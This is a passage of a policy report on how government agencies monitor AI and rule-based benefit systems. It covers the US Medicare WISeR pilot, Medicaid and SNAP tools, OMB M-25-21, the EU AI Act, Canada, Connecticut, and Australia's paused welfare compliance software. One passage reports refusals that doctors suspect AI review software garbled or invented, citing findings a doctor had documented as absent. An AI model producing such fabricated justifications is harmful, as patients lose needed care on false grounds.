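Some companies missed even the narrow limit. CMS required Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan because it had failed to decide requests within 72 hours, according to a law firm's briefing, Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and found in status reports from the first months that companies had missed the limit on a significant number of requests and that one request had gone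 unanswered for 83 days. An average that counts only completed decisions would leave out that request until it was answered.

Doctors in Ohio, where Innovaccer reviews requests, described the effects in a feedback survey among the records. One reported that cases had waited over a month and a half for a tracking number while the clinic cancelled operations. Such responses show that the delay in issuing tracking numbers, which CMS's headline figure leaves out, mattered to patients. The survey can't be used to estimate how common these waits were, because angry people are more likely to fill it in.

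Hospital figures from Washington State suggest that long waits affected more than a few cases. The University of Washington's medical system reported waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for epidurals in April. Hospitals surveyed by their state association said that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. These figures come from the *Snapshot Report* by Senator Maria Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot. The report says approvals previously took three days for standard requests and one day for urgent ones, the same as the time limits it attributes to CMS. Those may be targets rather than measured times, so the four-to-eight-week figure for procedures is probably a better guide to what changed.

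One patient's case shows why an agency needs to measure both time to decision and time to correction. Virtix took over three weeks to refuse 78-year-old Michael Edgerly an epidural, on 4 March, and another 26 days to approve it, on 30 March. He could not drive or leave the house during the wait, which lasted more than seven weeks from the first application.

Doctors were also paid late. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a radiologist in Tulsa said that claims that should be paid within 15 days were taking six to eight weeks. An executive at Zyter, the company handling Arizona, acknowledged a large payment backlog dating back to January. Late payment may make a clinic less willing to offer a treatment again, even though it doesn't delay the treatment already given.

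### Denials, errors and care that never happened

Two of the six companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to the status reports, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. CMS had released no comprehensive data of its own by late June, when the members of Congress asked for the numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state.

Even with complete data, the denial rate would depend on what CMS counted. For example, the company might receive one request for each of 100 patients and refuse 40, then approve 30 of those when their doctors try again. It would have refused 31% of requests (40 of 130), 40% of patients at first, and 10% of patients in the end. A company would prefer to quote the 10%, but that figure leaves out the 30 patients who had to wait for care it later approved.

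Companies can also make their figures look better by choosing which cases to count. The chief executive of Humata Health, which covers Oklahoma, told reporters that there was an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supported approval. That figure excludes every case the software classified as unsupported by the data, including any it classified wrongly, so it is closer to a measure of speed than of accuracy.

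Refusals for technical errors should be counted separately from refusals on medical grounds. The guide lets a company refuse a request for technical errors, which is a procedural denial, or because the treatment fails Medicare's medical criteria. A high rate of procedural denials would be a reason to make the forms clearer. A high rate of medical refusals might mean that doctors were requesting unsuitable care or that reviewers were too strict. Either explanation could account for Virtix's figures.

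Pooling the six companies' results would also mislead. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it could review them properly. A company that approves everything has no wrongful denials, but that doesn't show whether AI review works. Averaging its results with Virtix's would make the pilot look more lenient than it was for patients in Washington.

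A new exemption for reliable doctors will distort trends in denial rates. From July 2026, doctors with at least 10 requests and an approval rate of 90% or more could stop asking for approval. Suppose these doctors make 200 of a company's 1,000 requests, and the company refuses 5% of theirs and 30% of everyone else's. Once they stop asking, the company's denial rate rises from 25% to 30%, even though it judges the remaining requests as before.

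Some refusals look like mistakes by software. The Tulsa radiologist said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness as the reason. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal that discussed the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI invented or garbled the details. Humata's chief executive said he had heard of no such cases. A hurried human reviewer could also make the same errors. To find out whether the software was at fault, CMS would need its output and the clinician's decision for each request.

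The most informative evidence on the pilot's effects comes from outside CMS. Neprash and Barnett used a large set of medical records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidurals fell by 15.0% by June and the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a fall of about 20% for all the services together, but the changes in monthly numbers work out to roughly 16%, because epidurals are much more common than the other services.

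That drop includes requests that companies refused, requests they had not yet answered, and treatment that nobody requested because the process had become too much trouble. A denial rate does not count the last group. An Oklahoma farmer who already drove five hours for each injection had to make an extra trip because of the new rules, and was thinking of going to Kansas instead. Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the care people missed was wasteful or necessary.

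The government has a reasonable case for trying something. Its inspector general found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had grown by nearly 700% in two years, and warned of fraud. CMS also cites an earlier prior-authorisation programme for routine ambulance transport. According to the founding notice in the Federal Register (2025), that programme cut spending without raising emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Those measures suit ambulance trips to dialysis, where a missed trip can quickly become an emergency. But they would miss much of the harm from a delayed epidural, because a patient can spend six weeks in severe pain without going to hospital. For WISeR, CMS would also need to measure pain, mobility and opioid use.

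GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) covers the pilot's legal status, not its accuracy or speed. GAO concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO rejected the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance, partly because the new procedure could affect the outcome of claims, even though CMS had left the coverage criteria unchanged. Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot in the summer but lost a party-line vote, and TechTarget reports that CMS still plans to add services.

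CMS noticed many of the problems. EFF's index of the records shows that within three months the agency had sent formal requests for information or corrective plans to four of the six companies. But the public learned of most of this through a lawsuit.

### Medicaid eligibility systems

Medicaid covers about 67 million Americans who are poor or disabled. To decide who qualifies, most states use an older kind of software that applies fixed rules about income, age and disability. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run such systems.

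A Michigan woman with a rare inflammatory disease lost months of coverage in 2025 because the state's system failed to register her disability and used the wrong income formula, according to her lawyer. IBTimes UK's *Medicaid Denials Hit Disabled Americans as $768 Million Deloitte Systems Fail* summarises an investigation that found the system had rejected other disabled people or placed them in plans with less coverage. Deloitte said it had found no "system anomalies causing routine denials" of disabled people, and that states own the systems and set their specifications. The state said it knew of no widespread problem, but in January 2025 it had asked Deloitte to change the software after advocates complained that it was putting eligible applicants in a plan that covered only family planning.

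These statements are less contradictory than they seem. A disability rights group in Michigan receives two or three calls a month about similar denials. That is too few to establish a widespread fault, but it doesn't rule one out, because most people would never find the group. Deloitte's point about specifications also leaves room for error, since software that perfectly followed a wrong specification would pass every technical test and still refuse eligible people.

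Michigan could largely settle the question with data it already holds. It could list every applicant whose disability appears in its records, then count how many the system refused or put in a limited plan. The limited plans matter because they count as approvals in a normal denial rate. According to her mother and a lawyer, a young woman with Down syndrome in Texas lost full Medicaid and was wrongly enrolled in a women's health programme, which left her still covered on paper.

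In 2024 a federal judge ruled that similar software in Tennessee, built for the state by Deloitte, violated federal law and the US Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant in the class action. The judge wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need luck, perseverance and zealous lawyering to receive it. People who lack any of the three are unlikely to appear in appeal statistics.

The clearest example of a procedural failure was discovered in 2023, when states were rechecking everyone's eligibility after the pandemic. Federal rules told states to renew coverage automatically for each person they could confirm was eligible from existing data, but in many states the software checked the household as a unit. A parent might earn too much to qualify while their child still qualified, because the income limit is higher for children. When the system could not renew the parent, it sent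 the whole family a form, and if nobody returned it, the child lost coverage as well.

CMS wrote to every state about the fault in August 2023. About 30 states reported having it. CMS required them to stop procedural disenrolments for the people affected until they had fixed the fault or could protect those people another way. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

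States reported how many people they removed from Medicaid for procedural reasons, but the total combined parents who ignored a form with children who should never have needed one. A more useful measure would be the share of those removals in which the state could have confirmed eligibility from its own data. That share should be close to zero, and a state can calculate it without waiting for a complaint. The measure will soon matter more, because by January 2027 states must check that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, and people could lose coverage at any of these checks over missing proof.

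### AI checks on food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, has an official error rate that now gives states a financial reason to use AI. Each month, state reviewers examine a random sample of households that receive benefits, and federal reviewers recheck some of the cases. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, excluding small ones, divided by the benefits paid, so underpayments do not cancel out overpayments.

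The payment error rate does not include wrongful denials, because a refused household receives no payment and is not in the sample. Reviewers check refusals and terminations in a separate sample, which produces a separate rate. Delays do not count as payment errors either.

A 2025 law bases states' share of SNAP benefit costs on the payment error rate alone. The federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost: 5% if the rate is below 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. For a state that pays out $1 billion a year, a rise from 9.9% to 10% would add $1 million in errors and $50 million to the state's costs.

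This gives a state a reason to refuse doubtful applications. Suppose 1,000 households each apply for $300 a month, and 200 of them are ineligible. If the state approves them all, it makes $60,000 a month in wrong payments. If it refuses them all, its payment error rate is unaffected, but the 800 eligible households lose a total of $240,000 a month. Refusing eligible people is illegal and applicants can appeal, so no state is likely to go that far. But a caseworker who is unsure about one application must also choose between risking a wrong payment and risking a wrongful denial.

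Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible errors before payment. Michigan, whose error rate was nearly 10%, had begun using one by early 2026. A state official told legislators that the tool had scanned 17,500 cases in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The potential errors averaged about $100 for each of the 1,500 cases. If those were all the cases the tool flagged, it flagged about 9% of those it scanned.

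The official's figures measure activity, and the "potential" errors they count may include wrong flags. The total does not separate overpayments from underpayments, even though correcting an underpayment helps the family. It also does not show how long flagged families waited for food money. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked Michigan for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and applications from people whose first language is not English. The group worries that the state now has an incentive to wrongly deny benefits.

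A state could detect that outcome by adding wrongly denied benefits to both the numerator and the denominator of the official error rate. Suppose it pays $100 million a month, including $6 million in overpayments, underpays other households by $1 million and wrongly denies another $1 million. Its official rate is 7%, and the fuller rate is 8/101, or 7.9%. It then introduces an AI tool that cuts overpayments to $4 million but raises wrongful denials to $4 million, so total payments fall to $95 million. The official rate drops to 5/95, or 5.3%, and the state no longer has to pay any share of the benefits. The fuller rate rises to 9/99, or 9.1%. States already review a sample of denials, so they would mainly need to estimate what each wrongly denied household should have received.

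## What rules require agencies to monitor and when they must stop

Congress chose one error rate for food assistance and tied money to it, but rules on government AI mostly require an agency to monitor its tools without specifying what to measure. To judge these rules, it helps to ask what an agency has to measure, who sees the results, and what forces it to stop using a tool.

### The US federal memorandum

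The main rules for US federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced a similar memo from 2024.

Its strictest requirements cover only "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the tool's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB lists uses it presumes are high-impact, including judging benefit applications, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and allocating care in public insurance. If the invented benefits office were federal, its tool would be presumed high-impact. A use can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision.

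For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the tool before launch and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review;
- test the tool and have people review it periodically once it is in use, "where feasible", looking for harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights;
- train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, include a fail-safe;
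- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

OMB does not set a maximum error rate, require agencies to calculate override rates, or specify how often the periodic reviews should happen. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds that the memo shifted from its predecessor's continuous monitoring to reassessment on a schedule that each agency chooses. Nearly every benefits tool processes sensitive information, but *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports GAO's finding that OMB's guidance does not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI that does so.

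OMB could have required each agency to set and publish its own limit. A single limit would arguably be unsuitable, because an error rate that is acceptable for a cancer-screening aid would make little sense for a fraud score.

The memo requires agencies to stop using AI in two situations. They had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacks them. They must also have a plan to discontinue a tool that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must end the use altogether if they cannot properly reduce the risk.

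The first duty depends on process and the second on results, so a tool can satisfy one and fail the other. The benefits office could complete every assessment and still have 15% of its flags wrong, with staff catching about a quarter of those. It would have met the process requirements and could keep using the tool unless it decided that this performance was not "appropriate". Another office, whose flags are right 99% of the time, would have to switch its tool off if nobody had done the independent review. A poorly performing tool stays off until the agency acts "to achieve compliance with this memorandum", which is not the same as showing that the tool now works.

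Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with summaries of any waivers and of decisions that a use is not high-impact after all. They do not have to publish what their monitoring found. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly refused a benefit would need another legal basis to challenge the tool.

Even the inventories are unreliable. The Small Business Administration used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud as early as 2021 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

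### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Waivers are the most transparent way to avoid the requirements, and agencies have rarely used them.

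Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB sets no limit on how long a pilot can last or how many people it can affect. A one-year pilot at the benefits office would affect 120,000 applications.

Agencies can also reclassify a use if an official documents that a tool on OMB's list does not meet the definition of high-impact, usually because its output is not a "principal basis" for any decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 government uses, of which 12%, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies had ruled out another 110 that OMB's list presumed to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies,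 told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a tool is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use this exception. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's advice that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports the condition that the AI must not be a principal basis for the decision. It is one if an official merely ratifies its output, but not if the official independently reviews the applicant's record and decides on that basis.

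This distinction makes sense in principle, but an agency cannot apply it by reading a job description. Polish job counsellors also had the power to reject a tool's results, and they let more than 99% of them stand. To know whether its officials review the tool's results or merely approve them, an agency would have to measure how many of the tool's errors they catch. But the agency can avoid that check by assuming that they do review the results, because the tool then no longer counts as high-impact and OMB no longer requires the agency to monitor it.

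### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year to comply with M-25-21, and many had been preparing for longer. The 2024 memo set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for similar safeguards, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

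| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others out of deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
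| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols and an independent review unfinished |
| State | Had two remaining high-impact uses, with no information about appeals for either |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The four uses at Veterans Affairs are the best evidence that the deadline took tools out of service. The department retired some and returned others to an earlier stage, but its inventory does not show whether they worked badly or only lacked paperwork. Similarly, the 90 completed entries record that the department has a monitoring process but not how often each tool is wrong.

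Reclassification was sometimes reasonable. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at a national laboratory. That kind of product may well not be the principal basis for any decision about a person's rights. NASA's position is harder to defend. A spokesperson said the agency's high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the inventory listed two of them as incomplete. If the tool was already in use, the memo required NASA to stop using it.

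Energy also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found. The waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not appear to need one.

A department that has not published an inventory may still have adopted the safeguards. Homeland Security had also been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But outsiders could not check whether the safeguards were in place, and these departments run some of the government's most sensitive tools, including a Homeland Security app that identifies people from photographs.

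Homeland Security posted its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several puzzling changes:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the safeguards. The tool had been operational since September 2025.
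- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. A Brookings researcher could only guess that the score had not helped as intended.
- The Transportation Security Administration did the opposite and upgraded a screening tool to high-impact, but marked the appeal process "not applicable".

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. The department had just revised its AI policy. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, its chief AI officer can now waive any of the department's internal requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the exception is consistent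 with the law and government-wide policy. M-25-21 therefore still applies, but the department's additional protections are now easier to waive.

FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department still had no updated inventory by August. According to the January version, the FBI had not completed any of the required safeguards for its nine deployed high-impact uses. It should have switched those uses off unless it completed the safeguards by April or obtained waivers. FedScoop mentions no sign that the FBI switched them off, nor any action by OMB to make it do so.

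### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A public authority can be a deployer, and an agency that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer. The Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must also suspend the system if they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay.

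Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days. A deployer that identifies such an incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the regulator.

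This is a stronger trigger than OMB's, because an agency has to stop when it has grounds to suspect harm, even if its paperwork is complete. But an agency that never looks for errors is less likely to have a reason to suspect them. The Act sets no general error limit or override measure, and the provider's instructions largely determine what the agency monitors. If those instructions do not mention self-employed applicants, a benefits office could follow them and still miss the cluster of wrong flags in that group. The 2026 amendment lets agencies use sensitive data for bias checks but expressly does not require them to run any.

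Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator. An agency should usually keep them much longer. Problems can take years to surface, as with the Dutch student grants, and the agency can't calculate a catch rate for old cases without a record of the tool's recommendations.

The monitoring results go mainly to the provider and, when something goes wrong, to the regulator. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain documents through the regulator if they need them for their work. The public has no general right to see the error rates.

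Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same amendment, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The current dates are:

- **2 September 2027:** the European Commission must have published guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a template whose use is voluntary.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties, including Article 26, begin for uses such as benefit decisions. The original date was 2 August 2026.
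- **2 August 2028:** they begin for AI in certain regulated products.
- **2 August 2030:** they reach systems for public authorities that were already in service when the duties began and have not changed significantly in design.

Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little effect on benefits tools before December 2027 because, although they are outside the postponed chapter, the rules that define "high-risk" are inside it.

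The last date, August 2030, matters most for government. A benefits tool that goes live in November 2027 could run for two years and nine months before Article 26 applied to it. The grace period covers a type and model of system, so an agency that bought an identical copy in 2029 could also wait until August 2030. Because a significant redesign ends the grace period, an agency has some reason to keep an old version even when a redesign would make it more accurate. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

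### Canada and Connecticut

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to most federal departments since 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the government. Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable.

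The questionnaire asks whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs each override. A department earns points for such safeguards, and if it earns at least 80% of the available points, its risk score falls by 15%. A score of 55% would drop to about 47%, moving the system from the third level to the second, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department gets this credit for planning to log overrides, regardless of any errors later found through the log.

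Once a system is running, the department must monitor its outcomes and publish information on how effectively the system serves the programme's aims. This gives the public more information than the American and European rules do, although a department can describe effectiveness without giving an error rate. The directive does not set a level of performance below which a department must stop using a system.

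Connecticut passed Public Act 23-16 in 2023. Since February 2024, the law has required the state's Department of Administrative Services to assess the AI systems that state agencies use on an ongoing basis, to ensure that none results in unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. A central department may be more willing than the agency itself to report bad news. But the duty concerns discrimination, so a tool that wrongly refused people of every group equally often would pass.

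| | What an agency must measure | Who sees it | What forces a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Performance and harm, by methods it chooses | OMB; the public sees an inventory | Missing safeguards, or performance the agency considers too poor |
| EU AI Act | Operation, following the provider's instructions | The provider, and the regulator if there is a risk or serious incident | Reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or rights |
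| Canada's directive | Outcomes and effectiveness | The public sees the impact assessment and information on effectiveness | No stated level of performance |
| Connecticut's law | Discrimination | The central department; the public sees an inventory | Unlawful discrimination, though the law sets out no procedure for switching a tool off |

An agency that wants to know when to stop must therefore choose its own numerical limits, whichever of these rules it follows.

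### Fixed rules and the definition of AI

A federal agency needs no waiver for software that OMB does not count as AI. M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which leaves out even a program with thousands of handwritten rules. It also states that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a statistical model with three variables is covered.

Much of the software that decides who gets a benefit is therefore exempt. OMB's requirements also cover only the parts of a system that depend on AI. For its automated survivor benefits, Veterans Affairs might have to monitor whether the software reads death certificates correctly, but not whether the fixed rules then produce the right payment, even though auditors have found wrong payments.

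The EU's definition of AI, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, differs slightly in scope from the OECD's but also requires that a system "infers" how to generate outputs. The 2026 amendment lists expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, as a type of AI, so some rule-based software counts. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Dutch student finance profile would probably fall outside the definition, as might the system behind a series of unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia.

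Lawmakers have a practical reason for the exclusion, since without it an agency might have to write an impact assessment for every spreadsheet formula. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems but avoids that problem by applying only when a system makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client. That is a better test for monitoring because it depends on what the software does to people, not on how it was built.

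## Two systems that were paused and restarted

A pause is a stop that an agency can reverse once it has met stated conditions. The agency has to make sure the tool actually stops, handle cases in the meantime through a process called the fallback, and decide when to restart. Australia's employment department began pausing parts of its welfare compliance software in July 2024, and Essex Police in England paused its live facial recognition. Both systems restarted in 2026.

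### How 964 Australians lost their payments unlawfully

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework applies to jobseekers who miss tasks they must do in return for benefits, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. Outsourced employment providers set most people's tasks and report failures. The software applies fixed rules. People who miss tasks collect demerit points, and those with five may enter a "penalty zone" after two checks on whether they can comply. A first failure in the zone costs a week's payment, and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

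*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, traces the unlawful cancellations to a one-word change in the law. Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected someone's excuse now also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was a suitable response. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

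The software still cancelled the payment as soon as a Services Australia official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure. Nobody considered the additional question, and 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The benefit is usually below Australia's poverty line, so people who lose it can quickly miss rent or go without food.

The 964 cancellations were unlawful, but some of the people affected might also have lost their payments under a lawful process. Nobody can say how many, because no official made the decision the law required.

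Most monitoring measures would have missed this fault, which was concept drift in a fixed-rule system. The software followed its rules and made no recommendation that officials could override. A reviewer who compared the files with the agencies' procedures would have found no error, because the procedures, like the software's rules, had not changed.

### Why it took 17 months to notice

DEWR's officials believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and described a meeting about it as "critically important". It then accepted DEWR's answer that nothing needed to change.

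Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. To find the fault, someone would have had to trace each automated step back to the current wording of the act.

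Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost 10 months after the lawyers raised the issue. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, at about 36 a month, roughly 350 people would have lost their payments during the delay, more than 100 of them after the draft advice arrived.

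The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023 but concluded that the draft advice gave it enough reason to act. That seems right, and there is a good case for an even earlier pause. If the lawyers had been wrong, pausing would have meant that about 36 people a month kept a benefit for longer than they should have.

DEWR was also slow to tell others. It briefed the Ombudsman's staff on 27 November 2024, nearly five months after the pause. The same day, it briefed the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, according to ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024).

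### What DEWR paused, and whether the pauses held

DEWR went on to pause other powers one at a time over the following year.

| Paused | Type of decision | Status after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancelling payments for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancelling payments when a suspended person does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks | Resumed |
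| 5 March 2025 | Cancelling or withholding payments because a person left a job voluntarily or lost it through misconduct | Still paused |
| 6 March 2025 | Reducing payments for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Suspending or cancelling payments for refusing suitable work | Suspensions resumed, cancellations still paused |

DEWR never stopped the whole system, although Shepparton News describes all of it as paused since 2025. People still had to meet their obligations, and the software could still suspend their payments for most failures to do so. About 195,000 people had their payments suspended in the last three months of 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), an independent review that DEWR commissioned.

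For the paused powers, the fallback was to keep paying people. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework decisions and information for participants* describes updated systems and interim processes meant to stop decisions under those powers from affecting anyone's payment.

During the second pause, after 24 September 2024, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people for not reconnecting within four weeks, although DEWR had ordered these cancellations to stop. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused the cancellations and that it had since added daily manual checks. This kind of pause is easy to monitor because the correct number of cancellations is zero. A daily count from the first day would have revealed the problem at the first cancellation. In October 2025, more than a year after the pause began, DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted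 Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* still listed among its urgent tasks stronger checks that the pauses were working.

### A system that was risky to repair

Deloitte also examined three earlier incidents, which DEWR had called "IT defects" and which had affected at least 1,326 people. In two of them, the software had worked as designed, but the design was wrong because in 2018 its developers had not properly translated the policy into rules. This finding made Deloitte more confident that the software was technically stable but less confident in its decisions.

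In the other incident, DEWR's staff were correcting a fault that had affected 1,165 people when they introduced a new one, which led to wrong penalties for 73 more. Deloitte attributed this partly to years of quick fixes, which had left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code. DEWR also had no complete record of which part of the law each rule in the software came from.

Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. It also warned that further changes to the code were likely to cause more errors. DEWR therefore had a difficult choice, because it could not lawfully restart the paused decisions without changing a system that was dangerous to change. (Deloitte reissued its review in September 2025 to correct faulty citations, and said that its findings were unaffected.)

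### The conditions for restarting, and what DEWR did

The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR not resume cancellations for persistent failures until it had fixed the errors and had systems to ensure that cancellations were lawful. In October 2025, DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, promised more broadly that no reductions or cancellations would resume until it could be "clearly demonstrated" that the process behind them complied with the law.

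In August 2026 the secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two types of decision were due to resume on 26 October if testing of the software and the new safeguards succeeded. He confirmed the restart on 19 October, and it went ahead a week later.

Since then, a person who refuses suitable work can have their payment suspended. Anyone whose payment is suspended, for this or another failure, can lose it altogether if they do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of being notified. According to DEWR, it made several changes first:

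- The software now uses the correct dates to calculate the four weeks, and DEWR fixed the notices that tell people what they must do.
- Providers must declare that they are satisfied a person refused suitable work before they suspend a payment.
- Provider staff must complete training before they can use the compliance functions.
- DEWR erased all existing failures and lifted all active suspensions, so nobody could lose a payment because of a failure recorded under the old process.

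The clean start was a sensible precaution. The declaration is a weaker safeguard, because a busy provider can tick a box without considering the case, much as Polish job counsellors accepted nearly every profile. DEWR would need to check a sample of declarations against the evidence in the files. The team it has announced to oversee the system could do this.

DEWR's account of the restart lists improvements but gives no test results or error rate. "Clearly demonstrated" is a demanding standard, but DEWR set no numerical threshold for it, and the secretary who runs the system also decided whether the system had met it.

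The remaining powers are due to return in early 2027. Duggan told a Senate committee in June that restoring them required more substantial changes to software, procedures and the training of human decision-makers. They include the cancellation powers used in the 964 cases, where the law requires an official to exercise discretion. Correcting a date calculation is much easier than making sure that someone properly considers each person's circumstances.

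### The objections of welfare groups

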